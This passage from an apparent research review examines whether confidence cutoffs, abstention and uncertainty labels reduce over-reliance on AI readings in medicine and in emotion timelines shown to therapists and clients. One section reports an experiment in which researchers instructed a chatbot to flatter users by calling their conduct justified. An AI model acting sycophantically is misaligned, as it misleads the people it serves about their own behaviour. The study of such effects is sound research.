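The accuracy figures appear to contain an error. Accuracy reportedly fell by 1.5 percentage points with high confidence (p = 0.020) and by 8.7 points with low confidence (p = 0.675). For both results to be right, the first estimate would have to be about thirty times as precise as the second, yet the two trust estimates were about equally precise. Two of the numbers were probably swapped. If the p-values were swapped, accuracy fell when confidence was low, perhaps because those images were harder, and the claim about over-reliance has no support. If the estimates were swapped, the claim has stronger support than the paper suggests.

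Even correct figures would be hard to interpret, because Rezaeian and colleagues did not assign confidence at random. Clinicians saw low scores on images that were difficult for the AI. All the clinicians also went through the conditions in the same order.

### Definite and probabilistic advice for medical students

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. For each of 15 cases, students divided 100 points among five possible drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o, then divided the points again. Some students saw definite advice, such as "AI recommends medication B". Others saw the AI's two best options with probabilities, such as 70 percent for B and 30 percent for A. Half of each group also got a written explanation.

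The AI was right in about 73 percent of cases. The table gives the average share of points that students put on the right drug after seeing the advice:

| Advice | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Definite | 89.0% | 10.4% |
| Definite, explained | 95.6% | 7.3% |
| Probabilistic | 85.7% | 18.2% |
| Probabilistic, explained | 91.7% | 11.6% |

For advice without explanations, showing probabilities instead of definite advice raised accuracy by about 8 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 3 points when the AI was right. Because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong, overall accuracy was almost the same, at 67.7 percent with probabilities and 68.1 percent with definite advice. Whether the probabilities were worth showing therefore depends on how much worse it is to follow wrong advice than to doubt right advice, and where to put a cutoff depends on the same comparison.

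Khanna and colleagues emphasise that explanations did more harm when the advice was probabilistic, lowering accuracy on wrong advice by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 points when the advice was definite. Students with probabilistic advice still did better than those with definite advice, whether or not they saw an explanation. But an explanation can undo most of the benefit of showing uncertainty. When the advice was wrong, students who saw probabilities and an explanation did about as well (11.6 percent) as those who saw a definite recommendation without one (10.4 percent). A session classifier that shows "sad, 62%" next to a fluent paragraph about the client's flat voice could have the same problem.

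The probabilities may not account for all of the benefit. The probabilistic advice also included a second drug, which must sometimes have been the right one. Seeing this alternative could have helped students even if they ignored the numbers.

No version of the advice prevented over-trust. Students who at first gave the right drug the most points, and then saw wrong advice, afterwards put an average of only 35.7 percent on the right drug if the advice had no explanation and 21.3 percent if it had one. Moving towards the AI's answer was generally sensible, since the AI scored 73 percent on these questions and the students averaged 62 percent on a similar test. But the students had little ability to recognise when they should have kept their own answer.

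### Breast screening in Germany

The PRAIM study also tested a system with confidence cutoffs in ordinary practice, covering 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). In this screening program, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either radiologist suspects cancer, at least three radiologists discuss the case in a consensus conference and decide whether to call her back.

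The software, Vara MG, gives each examination a score from 0 to 1 and marks an examination only when its confidence is high. It tags examinations with very low scores as "normal". For very high scores, it has a "safety net" that alerts the radiologist if they judge the examination unsuspicious. The alert shows the suspected location, and the radiologist can accept or reject it. The software shows nothing for scores in between. The developers set the cutoffs to tag about 60 percent of examinations as normal and trigger the safety net for 1.5 percent, leaving roughly 40 percent unmarked.

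After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of the two used the software and 5.7 when neither did. The increase was 17.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 5.7 to 30.8 percent). They called back slightly fewer women with the software, 37.4 per 1,000 instead of 38.3.

These results are more persuasive than a 20-minute survey because they come from real patients and 119 radiologists. But they concern the software as a whole, not its cutoffs. No group saw a prediction for every examination, so we can't tell from the study whether leaving 40 percent unmarked was better than marking them all. Also, unlike most confidence displays, the safety net appears only after the radiologist has made a decision.

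PRAIM was not randomised either. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software, and the "normal" tag was often visible before they chose. Some read the "normal" examinations with the software and switched to another program for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this by giving more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group. Several alternative analyses gave similar results, but no adjustment is as reliable as random assignment. Some of the paper's authors work for Vara, which makes the software.

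It is also unclear how many of the additional cancers needed to be found. Much of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. This early form of cancer doesn't always become invasive. When the paper appeared, the researchers were still waiting for follow-up data on cancers diagnosed between screenings, which would show what the radiologists had missed.

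### When the AI was confident and wrong

A cutoff can't stop a wrong reading with a high score, so clinicians' reactions to such readings matter a great deal. The experiments with pharmacists, breast specialists and medical students don't report this case separately. Their closest evidence is that wrong advice misled the students more when it was definite than when it came with probabilities.

PRAIM provides some evidence, because every mark in it represents a confident prediction. Among women whose examinations were tagged "normal", radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women with the software (13 per 100,000) and 25 in 107,164 women without it (23 per 100,000). If both groups had the same underlying rate, the radiologists with the software missed about 16 cancers that they would otherwise have found. For comparison, the safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

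The numbers are small and the groups weren't random, so this difference is only a hint of over-trust. But radiologists sent "normal" examinations to a consensus conference about equally often in both groups (5.2 and 5.1 percent), so the tag doesn't seem to have stopped them from raising suspicions.

When the safety net contradicted the clinicians, they often overruled it, rejecting 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts they saw (52 percent). Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were right. Of the 1,077 alerts they accepted, about half led to no further examination, presumably because the consensus conference dismissed the suspicion. A therapist who reads "happy, 0.81" has no such conference to catch a mistake.

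### Clinicians with more training

Experience seems to protect clinicians from wrong AI advice. In Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues' *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), 20 radiology residents read 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step 77.3 percent of the time when the estimate fitted the case, but only 45.3 percent of the time when it was badly wrong. For residents in their fourth or fifth year, the figures were 90.7 and 89.3 percent.

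The number on the screen was the patient's risk, not the AI's confidence, and the wrong estimates differed from the appropriate ones by at least 33 percentage points. Experts can notice errors that large more easily than subtle ones. The less experienced residents also rated their confidence in the wrong estimates at 3 out of 5, while the others rated theirs at 1, so the two groups differed in suspicion as well as knowledge.

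Jabbour and colleagues found a similar pattern. Wrong predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy from 72 to 51 percent among physician assistants and nurse practitioners, and from 65 to 59 percent among physicians. The study was too small to test the difference between the two groups statistically.

Training did not give clinicians the same protection when the system withheld its prediction. Missed diagnoses then rose from 32 to 42 percent among the assistants and nurse practitioners, and from 41 to 48 percent among physicians. An expert may know enough to reject a wrong prediction of heart failure, but has nothing to reject when the prediction is missing. Years of practice might therefore help a therapist reject an implausible reading of "happy" but do little to help when the system gives no reading.

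Clinicians who are competent but unsure of themselves may also follow wrong advice. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, medical students whose initial answers were more accurate but less certain stayed with the right drug 22.4 percent of the time after seeing wrong advice, more than any other group. The rate was only 10.0 percent when the wrong advice came with an explanation.

### What prescribers say they want

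Clinicians like the idea of a confidence cutoff. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, surveyed 136 US prescribing clinicians about AI systems that would issue prescriptions on their own. A majority would not allow this unless the system stopped and passed the case to a clinician whenever its confidence was low. Respondents also rated systems with calibrated confidence as safer than those without it.

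The prescribers wanted different displays for different kinds of uncertainty. When the medical evidence didn't favour one treatment, they preferred a summary of the competing options. When the system had seen too few similar patients, more of them wanted no recommendation. This matches the distinction between showing "sad or neutral" for an ambiguous expression and "no reading" for an unfamiliar recording.

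These are preferences about a hypothetical system that most respondents opposed. No more than about 5 percent supported AI prescribing without a clinician's approval for new prescriptions, and only 23.5 percent did for refills of low-risk drugs in uncomplicated patients. Their answers show what would make such a system more acceptable, but not how they would treat a patient after it withheld its recommendation. The hospital experiment suggests that they might prescribe too little.

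### Therapists and psychiatrists

There is much less research on therapists. In 2018, Hirsch, Soma and colleagues studied how 21 counselors reacted to CORE-MI, a tool that rates how well a counselor conducts motivational interviewing, a method for helping people change their behaviour. According to a summary by C4TBH, a centre for technology and behavioural health, 10 novices and 11 experienced counselors recorded a mock session. The tool then scored each of them on qualities such as empathy, and the researchers interviewed them about the results.

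Novices seemed willing to accept the scores because they considered them objective. Experienced counselors were more likely to question a score that didn't match their own impression. Some found the measures hard to interpret, and four worried that employers could misuse them. *How good is your therapist?* (Nicodemo, 2018) quotes one participant as saying "It's hard to argue with a computer" and reports that the tool was about 90 percent accurate compared with a human expert.

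The difference between novices and experienced counselors resembles the one among radiology residents, but the evidence for it comes from interviews with 21 people. The researchers did not plant wrong scores to see who would accept them, so the novices may have been right to accept the scores they did. The tool also rated the counselor's own conduct, which people have reasons to defend. A therapist might give up her impression of a client's mood more easily than her opinion of her own empathy.

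Later studies have mostly measured attitudes. In a usability evaluation of CORE-MI, more than 80 percent of 21 providers found the tool easy to use and intended to adopt it, according to *Technology-Based Methods for Training Counseling Skills in Behavioral Health*. *Attitudes Toward the Adoption of 2 Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Mental Health Tools* surveyed future psychotherapists about a similar feedback tool. *Psychotherapists’ Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy* reports interviews with 18 therapists, who used generative AI mainly for supporting tasks such as drafting notes. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* concerns psychiatrists' preference for decision support from people.

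The nearest experiment in psychiatry tested medication recommendations. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, gave 220 clinicians written cases of depression, some with a treatment recommended by a machine-learning system. The recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' agreement with a consensus of expert psychopharmacologists.

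No published experiment appears to test a confidence cutoff, or a low-confidence label, on emotional readings shown to therapists or psychiatrists. Results from hospital medicine may not apply to them, because the hospital clinicians had never met their patients and knew only what was on the screen. A therapist who looks at a timeline after her own session remembers much of what happened, so she may depend less on the readings and be less likely to mistake a gap in the timeline for calm. A supervisor reviewing a colleague's session that she did not attend is in much the same position as the hospital clinicians.

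## Whether cutoffs and labels stop clients from over-trusting

A client who opens the timeline at home has an advantage over her therapist because the feelings it labels were her own. If segment 32 reads "happy", she can compare that with her memory of being terrified. A radiologist looking at a scan has no private evidence of this kind.

A client may only vaguely remember the moment a reading describes, and no later result will show her whether the reading was right. A radiologist, by comparison, may learn a year after overruling an alert that the patient had cancer. The reading can also change the feeling it describes, whereas a diagnosis doesn't change an X-ray. A client who sees "sad" beside the conversation about her father's house may start to feel sad about it, or remember the conversation as sadder than it was, and then agree with a reading that was wrong when the system made it.

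No published experiment seems to have tested a confidence cutoff on emotional readings shown to clients. The closest evidence comes from studies of devices that gave people feedback about themselves, and of decisions laypeople made about quarrels, money, films and skin.

### Emotion words attached to a body signal

Hollis and colleagues (2018) ran the most relevant experiment, reported in *On Being Told How We Feel*. They first surveyed 188 people and found strong interest in automatically tracking stress and emotion. Many expected such a system to measure their emotional experiences objectively.

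Hollis and colleagues then showed 64 participants data on their electrodermal activity, the electrical conductance of the skin. Conductance rises when people sweat slightly, whether from fear or excitement, so the signal alone doesn't identify an emotion. Dritsa and Houben (2025) point out in *The Data-Expectation Gap* that some companies present it as stress and others as excitement. Hollis and colleagues presented the data as a sign of being "stressed", as a sign of being "alert and engaged", or with no interpretation.

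People's judgments of their own emotions shifted significantly with the wording. The "stressed" version increased stress and the "alert and engaged" version reduced it. Participants described ways they had tested the system but still deferred to it. Some overrode their own judgment because they believed the system had privileged information about their emotions.

An emotion timeline consists almost entirely of such words, so this result is a serious warning. Hollis and colleagues varied the interpretation but not the confidence attached to it, so the result doesn't show what a cutoff would do. "Possibly stressed" might have had a weaker effect than "stressed", or the same one.

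The result also creates a problem for developers who use clients' self-reports as reference labels. Of the imagined session classifier's 650 readings above 0.70, 146 are wrong. If clients saw the readings before reporting what they felt, and came to agree with a fifth of the wrong ones, the developers would count only about 117 errors. Measured selective error would fall from 22.5 to 18 percent, and the system would appear to meet a 20 percent limit without any improvement in the classifier. Developers can avoid this by collecting self-reports before showing clients the readings.

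### A mood meter with random output

People can also find a reading plausible when it has no connection to them. Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018), in *Dice in the Black Box*, asked 12 people to write about three recent events that had affected them emotionally. A gauge on the page moved at random whenever they typed a word of more than four characters, but the instructions described it as the output of an algorithm that assessed how positive or negative their writing was.

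The median accuracy rating was 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 ("slightly accurate"). Several people tested the gauge by typing cheerful words and watching it, and some concluded that it worked. One excused its mistakes with "I did not give it enough to work with". Three wrote as if the algorithm might have detected how they really felt despite their words.

The pilot was small, and four of its 12 participants were acquaintances who helped the researchers fix the page. It also had no working mood meter for comparison, so people might give any such device a 5 out of politeness. Still, a developer shouldn't treat clients' opinion that the readings "feel accurate" as evidence that they are accurate.

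### People who believed themselves over a smartwatch

Dritsa and Houben found much more resistance. They gave 16 people a Fitbit for three weeks, asked them several times a day about their stress, sleep and activities, and then interviewed them. Fourteen said they ignored mismatches because they trusted their own feelings. One said, "The watch is not gonna tell me that I slept well."

Part of this confidence was hypothetical, since the interviewer also asked what people would do in situations such as getting a poor sleep score after a restful night. Some participants had behaved differently in practice. One man was content with his sleep until he saw a low score, then felt he hadn't slept so well and was "demotivated for the day". One woman came to trust the sleep data because it usually agreed with her own impression, and when the two disagreed she doubted herself.

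Her case complicates the usual argument for cutoffs. A good cutoff means the readings clients see are right more often. This gives clients good reason to trust the readings, but that trust may make them less likely to object when one is wrong.

A wrong reading could also hurt people who didn't believe it. Four participants felt worse when the watch showed a bad state as a good one, mostly because they were exhausted and wanted the score to reflect that. A terrified client might react the same way to "happy, 0.81", even if she was sure it was wrong.

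Many mismatches probably went unnoticed. In the records, eight participants gave very different ratings to nights with similar sleep scores. One man got a score of 85 on two nights, though he had rated one 4 out of 7 and the other 7. Only two of the eight mentioned any such inconsistency in the interviews.

Dritsa and Houben also analysed 200 online reviews of smartwatches, which show how people usually catch errors. In 55 percent of the reviews, the data made no sense, as when a watch counted steps for someone in a wheelchair. In 29 percent, the reviewer had compared the watch with another measurement, such as a chest strap. In only 10 percent did the data conflict with how the person felt. Most reviews concerned steps, heart rate and location, so feelings had little bearing on them. But a client who disputes a reading of "sad" has no other measurement to compare it with and must rely on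 her feelings alone.

The smartwatch and skin-conductance results may be compatible if people reject readings that contradict feelings they are sure of but accept suggestions about feelings they are unsure of. People can tell without a score that they slept badly after a night of insomnia, but it is much harder to tell whether mild physical tension is stress or alertness. If this explanation is right, over-trust would be most common among clients who struggle to identify their feelings, the same clients for whom an emotion timeline seems most useful.

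### Warning labels on a flattering chatbot

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether warnings protect users on a subject close to therapy. Their 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, a kind of flattery called *sycophancy*.

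A quarter of the participants saw no label. For the others, one of three banners stayed above the chat throughout:

- "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- A warning that the chatbot might agree with users and validate them even when they were wrong.
- The same warning with a statement that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The table gives the effects of the two longer labels as Cohen's *d*, the difference from the unlabelled group divided by the standard deviation.

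| Outcome | Sycophancy warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | -0.18 | -0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | -0.11 | -0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | -0.11 | -0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | -0.15 | -0.11 |
| Belief that one had been in the right | -0.08 | -0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 | -0.01 |

The label had small but statistically significant effects on trust, objectivity and future use, and no significant effect on people's view of the conflict. A *d* of -0.18 for trust means that about 57 percent of people without the label trusted the chatbot more than the average person with it did.

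Labels may change opinions of the system without reducing its influence, as Ibrahim and colleagues conclude, but the evidence for that contrast is weaker than their paper's title suggests. The confidence intervals for the labels' effect on people's belief that they had been in the right extend to -0.19 and -0.20, so the labels could have affected that belief as much as they affected trust. The intervals also don't exclude an effect of 0.15, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the smallest worth detecting. It is safer to conclude that the labels had little or no influence on how people judged their own behaviour.

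People also felt just as understood and cared for by the chatbot when they saw the labels, and the researchers suggest that this feeling is one way the chatbot influences them. Another suggestion is that people don't see a general warning as relevant to them, because they tend to think that biases affect others.

As with an emotional reading, people in this experiment were judging themselves and had no correct answer to consult. However, the banner covered the whole conversation and didn't single out any doubtful statement, so the experiment is better evidence about a notice such as "AI readings may be wrong" at the top of a timeline than about a question mark next to "sad, 0.62". A flattering chatbot also differs from a reading because it supports what the user would like to believe, while a reading may contradict it.

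### Withholding advice about money

Abstention has its own effect on how people treat the advice they do get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, analysed eight financial decisions by each of 455 people. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. For one group, the AI always gave advice. For the other, it showed "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions in the middle of the series. Both groups got the same kind of advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation:

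| Participants | Always advised | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 115 who rated their financial skill highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| 340 others | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The two groups of participants responded significantly differently to abstention, although the decline in one group was not significant by itself. Participants' actual accuracy didn't predict their response, so it seems to depend on how expert they believe they are.

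Withholding some of the advice apparently stopped self-rated experts from tiring of it. Among those whose first choice was wrong, acceptance was similar in both groups before any advice was withheld (60.6 and 56.7 percent). Afterwards it was 67.2 percent with abstention and 41.4 percent without. Experts in the abstention group also reported less mental effort, 2.14 instead of 2.64 on a five-point scale. But the researchers estimate that the lower effort raised acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, so most of the 15-point difference needs another explanation.

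All the advice in this experiment was right, so the experiment can't measure over-trust. If the gaps on the session timeline made a client more receptive, she would presumably also accept more of the wrong readings that pass the cutoff. A client who feels sure of her own emotions might correspond to the self-rated experts, but that is a guess. People may treat advice about a credit card very differently from a claim about their grief.

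### Giving up "I don't know"

An AI reading on the screen may make a client less likely to say "I don't know what I felt." That can be the most accurate thing she says in a session, and a therapist will often want to explore it.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this question with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. In some groups, people earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one.

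| Experiment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 44% | 3% |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

In every experiment before experiment 4, people had to ask for the advice. In experiment 4 it appeared automatically, as a reading on a timeline does, and the effect was about the same. People also became more confident as they became less accurate. In experiment 2, with no money at stake, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 when AI was available, while the share of right answers fell from 28 to 10 percent.

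Financial incentives made people request the AI's advice less often and raised their accuracy when AI was available, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. Clients have no comparable incentive, because nobody penalises them for agreeing with a wrong reading.

None of the advice came with a confidence score or a low-confidence label, so Marcoccia and colleagues can't show whether one would have led people to go back to answering "I don't know". Most people also have no stake in a film character's hairstyle and no private knowledge of it, whereas a client knows more about her own feelings, at least when they were strong.

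### Laypeople and doctors judging skin

One large experiment did show laypeople a confidence score. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Each participant judged 12 photographs with and without AI, which was right on ten of them and wrong on two. Overall, accuracy rose from 69.7 to 75.8 percent with AI. The table gives the change in percentage points for each of four displays:

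| Display | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence score only | +8.6 | -14.6 |
| Highlighted areas of the photograph | +9.5 | -15.3 |
| Similar photographs with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | -17.0 |
| Explanation written by a language model | +13.4 | -21.1 |

The confidence score didn't stop people from following wrong diagnoses. It may have reduced the harm, but we can't tell because no version of the experiment included a group that saw the diagnosis alone. Written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

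As in the hospital experiment, these figures allow a rough estimate of when a reading is worth showing. If *p* is the chance that the AI is right, the simplest display improves laypeople's accuracy when

$$8.6p > 14.6(1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{14.6}{23.2} \approx 0.63$$

This is close to the hospital estimate of 0.62, so it also implies that withholding the session classifier's readings below 0.70 would help. However, the calculation treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, and laypeople's skill at judging moles is a poor proxy for how well a client knows herself.

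The 153 primary care doctors in the study had the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph without a list of options. They were right 11.5 percent of the time without AI and about 21.5 percentage points more often with it. Wrong AI advice hardly changed their accuracy. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience, but doctors who are right in only one case out of nine have little accuracy to lose. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence that training helps. More of the students than of the doctors were right only on cases the AI also got right.

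Clients know their own experience well but are laypeople when it comes to diagnoses, so the skin results seem to apply more to a reading of "signs of depression" than to one of "sad". Even for "signs of depression", the match is imperfect, because participants judged photographs of strangers and had no reason to fear the answer.

### The case for not showing readings to clients

If the client's own account decides whether a reading of "sad" is right, the reading can never be more accurate than she is. When she knows what she felt, the reading is at best redundant, and if it's wrong it may annoy her or do worse. It could inform her only when she is unsure or has forgotten, but then she can't check it. This is a strong argument against showing clients readings of their momentary emotions, and it applies even with a confidence cutoff.

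The skin-conductance experiment supports the argument most directly, because the words changed how people felt. In the film experiments, people readily gave up an honest "I don't know", and the warning-label experiment suggests that a general notice is unlikely to protect them.

Some people also dislike having software interpret their feelings. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), a study of AI that helps people rephrase negative thoughts, one participant objected that the AI "knows nothing about me beyond the written text". Another said that its attempts at validation sometimes felt patronising. This AI wrote in the user's own voice, which is more intrusive than a word on a timeline.

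In a study by Kim and Park, of Seoul National University of Science and Technology, 78 undergraduates took a quiz, wrote a short reflection and analysed some data during a 90-minute class. The students believed that software was responding to them, but a person was controlling it. Some got feedback that inferred their emotion and explained why, some got an inference without an explanation, and some got feedback that deliberately inferred no emotion.

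The students rated the feedback from 1 to 7 on perceived accuracy, interpretability, emotional comfort, willingness to reuse it, usefulness and trust. Feedback with explained inferences scored highest on all six, feedback with no inference came second, and feedback with unexplained inferences scored lowest. So showing only the label "sad" may be received worse than showing no inference. The study did not test whether students believed wrong inferences. In the skin experiment, explanations misled laypeople most, so the version clients like best could also lead to the most over-trust.

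Hiding the readings from clients can also cause problems, because the therapist may base her view of a client on an error that the client never gets a chance to correct. Many people also want this kind of feedback. In *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025), 58.3 percent of the participants who used a dashboard of their own emotions in online discussions appreciated it, although four reported that it didn't match what they had felt.

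### The case for sharing readings as questions to discuss

A therapist could instead use the reading to start a conversation. The client might explain what the classifier missed, or notice something she had overlooked. If she disagreed with the reading, the therapist would accept her account over the classifier's.

*Speejis* (2025) studied voice messages with automatic emotion symbols. When two participants disagreed with the system's readings, the researchers asked them to record the message again and show what they meant. One realised that their voice dropped at the end of sentences, which explained the "sad" reading, but insisted that this was how they spoke. The other was surprised that the reading matched what they had intended. After the conversation, one person kept their view and the other revised it, which is what a therapist would hope for. But there were only two people and no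 independent record of what either had felt, so a wrong reading could equally have persuaded the second.

Xu similarly argues in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, that medical AI should help patients arrive with observations, remaining uncertainties and questions for the doctor instead of a verdict. The experiment inspired this recommendation, but no group in it tried such a design.

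The wording of the question probably matters. "Were you sad here?" still suggests an emotion, and Hollis and colleagues found that such suggestions can change how people feel. "Your voice got quieter here. What was going on for you?" gives the client the observation without the interpretation. The therapist could mention the reading afterwards, if at all, so that it doesn't influence the client's initial account. However, a therapist who has seen "sad" may still steer the conversation towards it.

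The evidence against showing clients bare emotion words is stronger than the evidence for any particular way of discussing them. Until someone tests the alternatives, the more cautious choice is to keep readings such as "sad" off the client's screen and, where the law allows therapists to use such readings, let the therapist ask the client about the moment the reading came from. An app that a client uses alone is a poor place to ask such questions, because nobody is there to respond if the answer is worrying.

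A reading of "signs of depression" needs a different policy, because the client could learn something new from it, and withholding it could delay treatment. A clinician could tell her the result and offer a diagnostic interview at the same time, so that she doesn't have to decide alone whether to believe it.

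## Testing a cutoff and its label before and after release

Developers should test the cutoff on recordings first and then test the display on people, whether a clinic shows readings only to therapists or also to clients. A cutoff chosen because it looked good on 1,000 segments will look good on those same segments, so developers should fix the classifier, the scores and the cutoff, then run them once on segments from other clients. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) worked this way with image classifiers in *The Margin Knows the Background*, and disclosed that they had run the test images once before, while checking their software. Other developers should also disclose any earlier runs, because every extra look at the test data is a chance to adjust something.

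### Wrong readings that pass

After recalibration, the imagined session classifier shows half of its readings at a cutoff of 0.70, and 19 percent of those are wrong. A therapist who looks at ten of them after a session avoids seeing an error only if all ten are right. If the readings are independent, the chance of at least one error is

$$1 - 0.81^{10} \approx 0.88$$

She would see at least one wrong reading that looks like the right ones in about 88 percent of sessions. Selective error would have to be under 7 percent to bring that below half.

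Errors tend to cluster in particular clients, perhaps because a client speaks quietly or smiles when she is nervous. The average is still 1.9 wrong readings in ten, but some sessions will have none and others five or six. Developers should therefore report how errors are spread across sessions as well as the overall rate.

They should also count how many of the classifier's errors the cutoff stops. The session classifier makes 330 errors in 1,000 segments. The cutoff stops 235 of them (71 percent) but also withholds 265 correct readings. Alshamlan's rule for brain scans stopped 12 of 34 errors (35 percent).

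### Serious cases that the system missed

An average can hide serious errors. If the classifier has a class for suicidal distress, the developers should review every test segment with that reference label and record whether the system showed the label, showed another emotion or withheld the reading. For each miss, they should look up the score for "suicidal distress". A score of 0.35 suggests that a lower cutoff for this class could have caught the segment, but no usable cutoff would have caught one that scored 0.01.

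In *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, Halil, Sitnikov and colleagues (2026) tested stroke detection by BrainScan, commercial software that looks for strokes and bleeding on head scans. They ran it on 1,419 scans at a Bulgarian hospital without showing the treating doctors its output. BrainScan's threshold separates "stroke" from "no stroke", so it is a decision threshold rather than a confidence cutoff, but a confidence cutoff can be checked the same way.

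Of 201 scans with a stroke caused by a blocked artery, BrainScan flagged 119. The 82 it missed had a median score of 0.18. About a quarter of them scored above 0.35, and at least a quarter scored zero or close to it. Lowering the threshold to 0.055 would have detected 54 more strokes, raising the share detected from 59 to 86 percent.

The paper also reports that specificity, the share of stroke-free scans that the software correctly left unflagged, stayed at 99.8 percent however low the threshold was set. This is because scores were missing for the 1,216 stroke-free scans that BrainScan had not flagged, and the researchers entered zero for all of them, so lowering the threshold could never turn one into a false alarm. If a tenth of those scans really scored above 0.055, the lower threshold would produce about 122 more false alarms while detecting 54 more strokes. Detecting those strokes might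 still justify the false alarms, but the study can't show how many there would be. Developers need to save the score of every case, including the unremarkable ones.

Serious cases are usually rare, so measuring how often they are detected takes many recordings. With 201 strokes, the margin of error on the detection rate was about 7 percentage points either way. Halil and colleagues calculate that a margin of 5 points would have required 366 strokes and about 2,578 scans, and a margin of 3 points would have required 1,021 strokes and about 7,191 scans. If one segment in a hundred showed suicidal distress, collecting 366 such segments would take about 183 full sessions. More would be needed in practice, because several of the segments would come from the same client. A developer with 20 recorded sessions has too little data to report a reliable detection rate for suicidal distress.

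### Keeping withheld readings in the denominator

Accuracy on the readings that pass is the figure a vendor is most likely to advertise, and the easiest to improve by showing less. For the session classifier:

| Coverage | Right, as a share of readings shown | Right and shown, as a share of all readings |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| 80% | 73.5% | 58.8% |
| 65% | 77.5% | 50.4% |
| 50% | 81.0% | 40.5% |
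| 30% | 85.0% | 25.5% |

The last column has the opposite bias. Withholding readings can only lower it, so having no cutoff always scores best. A report is clearest when it gives the shares of all readings that are shown and right, shown and wrong, and withheld. At 50 percent coverage, those shares are 40.5 percent, 9.5 percent, and 50 percent.

A yes-or-no reading needs one more distinction, because a withheld case may or may not have the condition. Suppose a tool for "signs of depression" screens 1,000 clients, 200 of whom are depressed according to a clinical interview:

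| Tool's result | Depressed | Not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of depression | 120 | 80 |
| Withheld | 50 | 150 |
| No signs of depression | 30 | 570 |

The developers can treat the middle row in three ways:

| Withheld results | Depressed clients detected | Other clients correctly ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 120/150 = 80% | 570/650 = 88% |
| Counted as "signs" | 170/200 = 85% | 570/800 = 71% |
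| Counted as "no signs" | 120/200 = 60% | 720/800 = 90% |

Which row applies depends on what the clinic does when the tool withholds a result. If it interviews everyone whose result was withheld, the second row applies, and 230 people without depression get an interview. If nobody follows up, the third row applies, and 80 of the 200 depressed clients go undetected. The first row doesn't describe any actual clinic, because it leaves out a fifth of the people who came in.

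The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) supports this approach. It calls it inappropriate to discard equivocal results when calculating accuracy. It suggests reporting accuracy twice, once with those results counted as positive and once as negative, though it adds that this may not suit every study. It also asks for the number of equivocal results in each reference category, which is the middle row of the example. The guidance isn't binding, and it assumes one sample per patient, so a developer with 200 segments per client needs other methods to calculate margins of error.

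Leaving out inconclusive results can make a test look much more accurate. In *Diagnostic accuracy studies* (*BMJ*, 2013), Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues reworked results for a type of scan used to detect bladder cancer. The scan was inconclusive in 15 percent of patients. Accuracy was 99 percent when these patients were left out and 84 percent when they were kept in the denominator. They would have needed an invasive examination anyway, so the researchers also calculated the results with them counted as positive. The chance that a positive result meant cancer then fell from 99 to 58 percent.

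Shinkins and colleagues separate these results from failed tests, such as a contaminated sample. Developers of a session classifier should do the same. If the microphone was off, they should report a failed recording and its cause. If the recording was fine but the score was 0.62, they should report a withheld reading. Counting the two together would make a clinic with bad microphones appear to have clients whose sessions are unusually hard to classify.

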